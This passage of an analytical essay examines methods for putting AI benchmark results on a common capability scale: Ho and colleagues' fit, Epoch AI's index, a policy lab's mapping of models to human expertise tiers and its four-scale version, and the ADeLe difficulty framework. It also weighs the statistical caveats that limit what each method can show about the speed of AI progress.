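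Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Adding five to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fix the position of the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. They also set WinoGrande's slope to 1, which fixes the size of the scale's units. The fit uses no release dates, so any trend over time must come from the scores.

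As in the Capabilities Index, each model provides one point for the trend. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

The estimate therefore does not depend much on which benchmarks are in the data. But every repetition used largely the same releases, so the test barely measures how much the estimate depends on them. The choice of period mattered more, since the main analysis starts in 2023 and adding earlier models lowered the estimated speed to 0.42 units a year, although Ho and colleagues consider the older data less reliable.

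Redundant benchmarks can still distort a common scale. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. If someone entered the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro separately, every model's estimated capability would shift towards its MMLU-Pro results. The trend would still have one point per model, so the distortion would be much smaller than in a list of crossings. Using answers to individual questions would avoid the problem, but many developers publish only overall scores.

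A common scale does not guarantee reliable evidence of acceleration either. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress never sped up, and their procedure still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. They recommend the procedure for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

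The main assumption is that one number is enough to describe a model. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) offers a reason to expect this to be at least approximately true, which is that all current language models have similar pretraining, and this may matter more for their scores than anything developers do later. But the paper checks the idea on five MMLU subjects, which are more alike than a chemistry exam and a computer-use test.

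Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. In its example, a model's mathematics results fit a general score of 160, but its overall score is 155. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that five-point difference is about four months of progress. A forecaster who used only the general score would expect the model to pass its mathematics baselines about four months later than it did.

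### Groups of people on the same scale

A capability score can't be compared with human performance until people are placed on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (March 2026) does this by treating each group of people as if it were another model. The groups, or human tiers, range from crowd workers to elite performers, and their benchmark scores come from existing literature.

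| Human tier | Capability | When the AI trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist, educated but from another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The three dates up to 2025 describe one traversal, from average human to domain expert, which took about 29 months. It counts as one traversal even though the lab used 31 benchmarks, 30 of them from Ho and colleagues' 38 and one on finance. The dates also depend less on any single publishing decision, because they come from a straight line through the scores of the top three models at each time. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts' score when it came out, two months before the date given for them.

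The dates cannot show whether progress accelerated, because the lab fitted a straight line, which has the same slope everywhere. That is why the speeds match so closely, with AI taking 14 months to cover the 0.99 units from average human to skilled generalist and 15 months to cover the next 1.00 units.

The human scores are the weakest part of this estimate. Most groups have only two to four scores. The top-performer tier is based on the best player of GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, and one mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lab's forecast interval for passing that tier, May 2027 to March 2028, doesn't include uncertainty about where the tier belongs on the scale.

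The order of the tiers also depends on which tests are in the data. The lab removed eight benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and ARC-AGI, that are easy for most people but were long hard for AI models. With those benchmarks included, average humans ranked above domain experts, because ordinary volunteers had mostly taken the tests that are easy for people, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. The 29-month figure therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests. Removing tasks on which people have an advantage may also make AI appear to move through the tiers faster than it would on a broader selection.

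A commenter objected that AI could not have passed average people, generalists and experts in any general sense, since all three groups are still employable. The lab replied that its claim was about accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks, and that real experts had taken these tests and scored below the leading models.

### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026, the lab published a version with four scales, which can include the eight benchmarks it had removed. It uses a standard extension of the one-scale formula, which *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives for individual questions. With four skills, the formula is:

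probability of a correct answer = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

Each θ is the test-taker's ability in one skill, each a measures how much the question draws on that skill, and b sets the difficulty. The lab applied the formula to whole benchmarks and allowed for lucky guesses, so scores on a four-option exam start at 25%. A strong skill can make up for a weak one, so a model with abilities of 2 and 0 would get the same score as a model with 1 and 1 on a benchmark that weights the two skills equally. The lab also tried a formula in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculations did not converge.

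The lab named each scale after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Leading models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions about hazardous chemistry and biology | Probably above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, below domain experts |
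| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody had run them on these tests |

The puzzle result may already be out of date, because the lab wrote before GPT-6 Astra was released. Astra has since outperformed members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, but that does not show whether it also outperforms experts.

If models pass the same human tier at different times on different scales, one release can provide more than one observation of traversal speed. It would provide at most four if the four scales were fully independent, or three without the legacy scale. However, some correlation is likely because the scales share the release's training run and publication date. With a correlation of 0.5 between the three remaining scales, a release would provide the equivalent of 1.5 independent observations.

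The lab left out individual benchmark scores and tested how well different numbers of scales predicted them. Four scales did better than one or three. But only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of scales.

The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is that each new model in a series is likely to be better than the previous one, with a larger expected gain after a longer gap. Ho and colleagues' scale uses no dates, but the lab's method assumes some progress over time before taking any scores into account. For a model with few scores, part of the measured improvement may come from that assumption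 rather than the scores. The problem is worst on the legacy scale, where the assumption largely determines the positions of recent models, so the lab made no forecast there.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six but fit the scores equally well, so the data do not show which placement is right. In the six runs, the leading models have probably passed average humans on puzzles and should pass a committee of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. In the four runs, they are still below average humans on puzzles but about to pass every tier on agentic tasks.

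The two versions also differ on scientific knowledge. In the March version, AI reached the domain-expert tier in May 2025. In the September version, every model since 2023 is above all the human tiers on the science scale. The lab thinks this is because such tests reward broad recall, which is easier for models than doing research. On the hazardous-chemistry questions, for example, PhDs in the field scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%. The 29-month traversal has no counterpart on the new science scale, although the two versions use many of the same scores. A common scale can keep an analyst from counting one release twenty times, but it can't make a traversal time reliable if the human tiers move this much.

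### Difficulty levels fixed in advance

ADeLe, a framework by Zhou and colleagues, sets difficulty levels without using the results of the models being tested. An AI model rates each question on 18 dimensions, including fields of knowledge and kinds of reasoning, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. In chemistry, for example, a level 3 question would require high-school knowledge and a level 5 question graduate knowledge. The first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, as long as those questions aren't rated higher on any other dimension. Because the levels are fixed, a model's score stays the same when researchers add new models, whereas Epoch AI has to recalculate its whole index.

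The Policy Lab combined ADeLe's 18 dimensions into ten groups and plotted the scores of 21 language models by release date. In each group, it fitted a straight line to the models that had set or matched a record. The lines fitted well except on the attention and scan dimension, and the lab saw no sign that progress had sped up or slowed down. The volume dimension is proportional to the logarithm of the time a person would need for a question. The steady rise in volume scores therefore implies exponential growth in the length of the tasks models can do, which agrees with METR's results.

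These straight lines are weak evidence against the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. They come from only 21 models, none of them Claude models, and a straight line cannot show acceleration even if it occurred. No question has a level above 5, so the strongest models' scores depend on how reliably they answer questions well below their limit. The ten lines are also not ten separate confirmations, because they all come from the same models.

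The school-age baseline that models passed in 2023 and 2024 comes from 183 questions in TIMSS, an international test of 13- to 14-year-olds. To represent a student at the top 20% mark, the lab imagined one who answers every question that at least 20% of students got right and misses all the others. A real student at that level would probably miss some of the easier questions, so the baseline may be a little too high. The lab could make the comparison in only seven of the ten groups of dimensions.

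ADeLe scores may also make the dimensions look more alike than they are. A question might be at level 4 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and level 3 in natural sciences. A model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences would probably fail it because it lacks the scientific knowledge. The scoring method would count this failure only toward the formal-science score, because that is the question's highest level. A weakness in one field can therefore lower a model's score in another. An analyst who used the correlations between these scores to decide how many observations a release is worth might then count too few.
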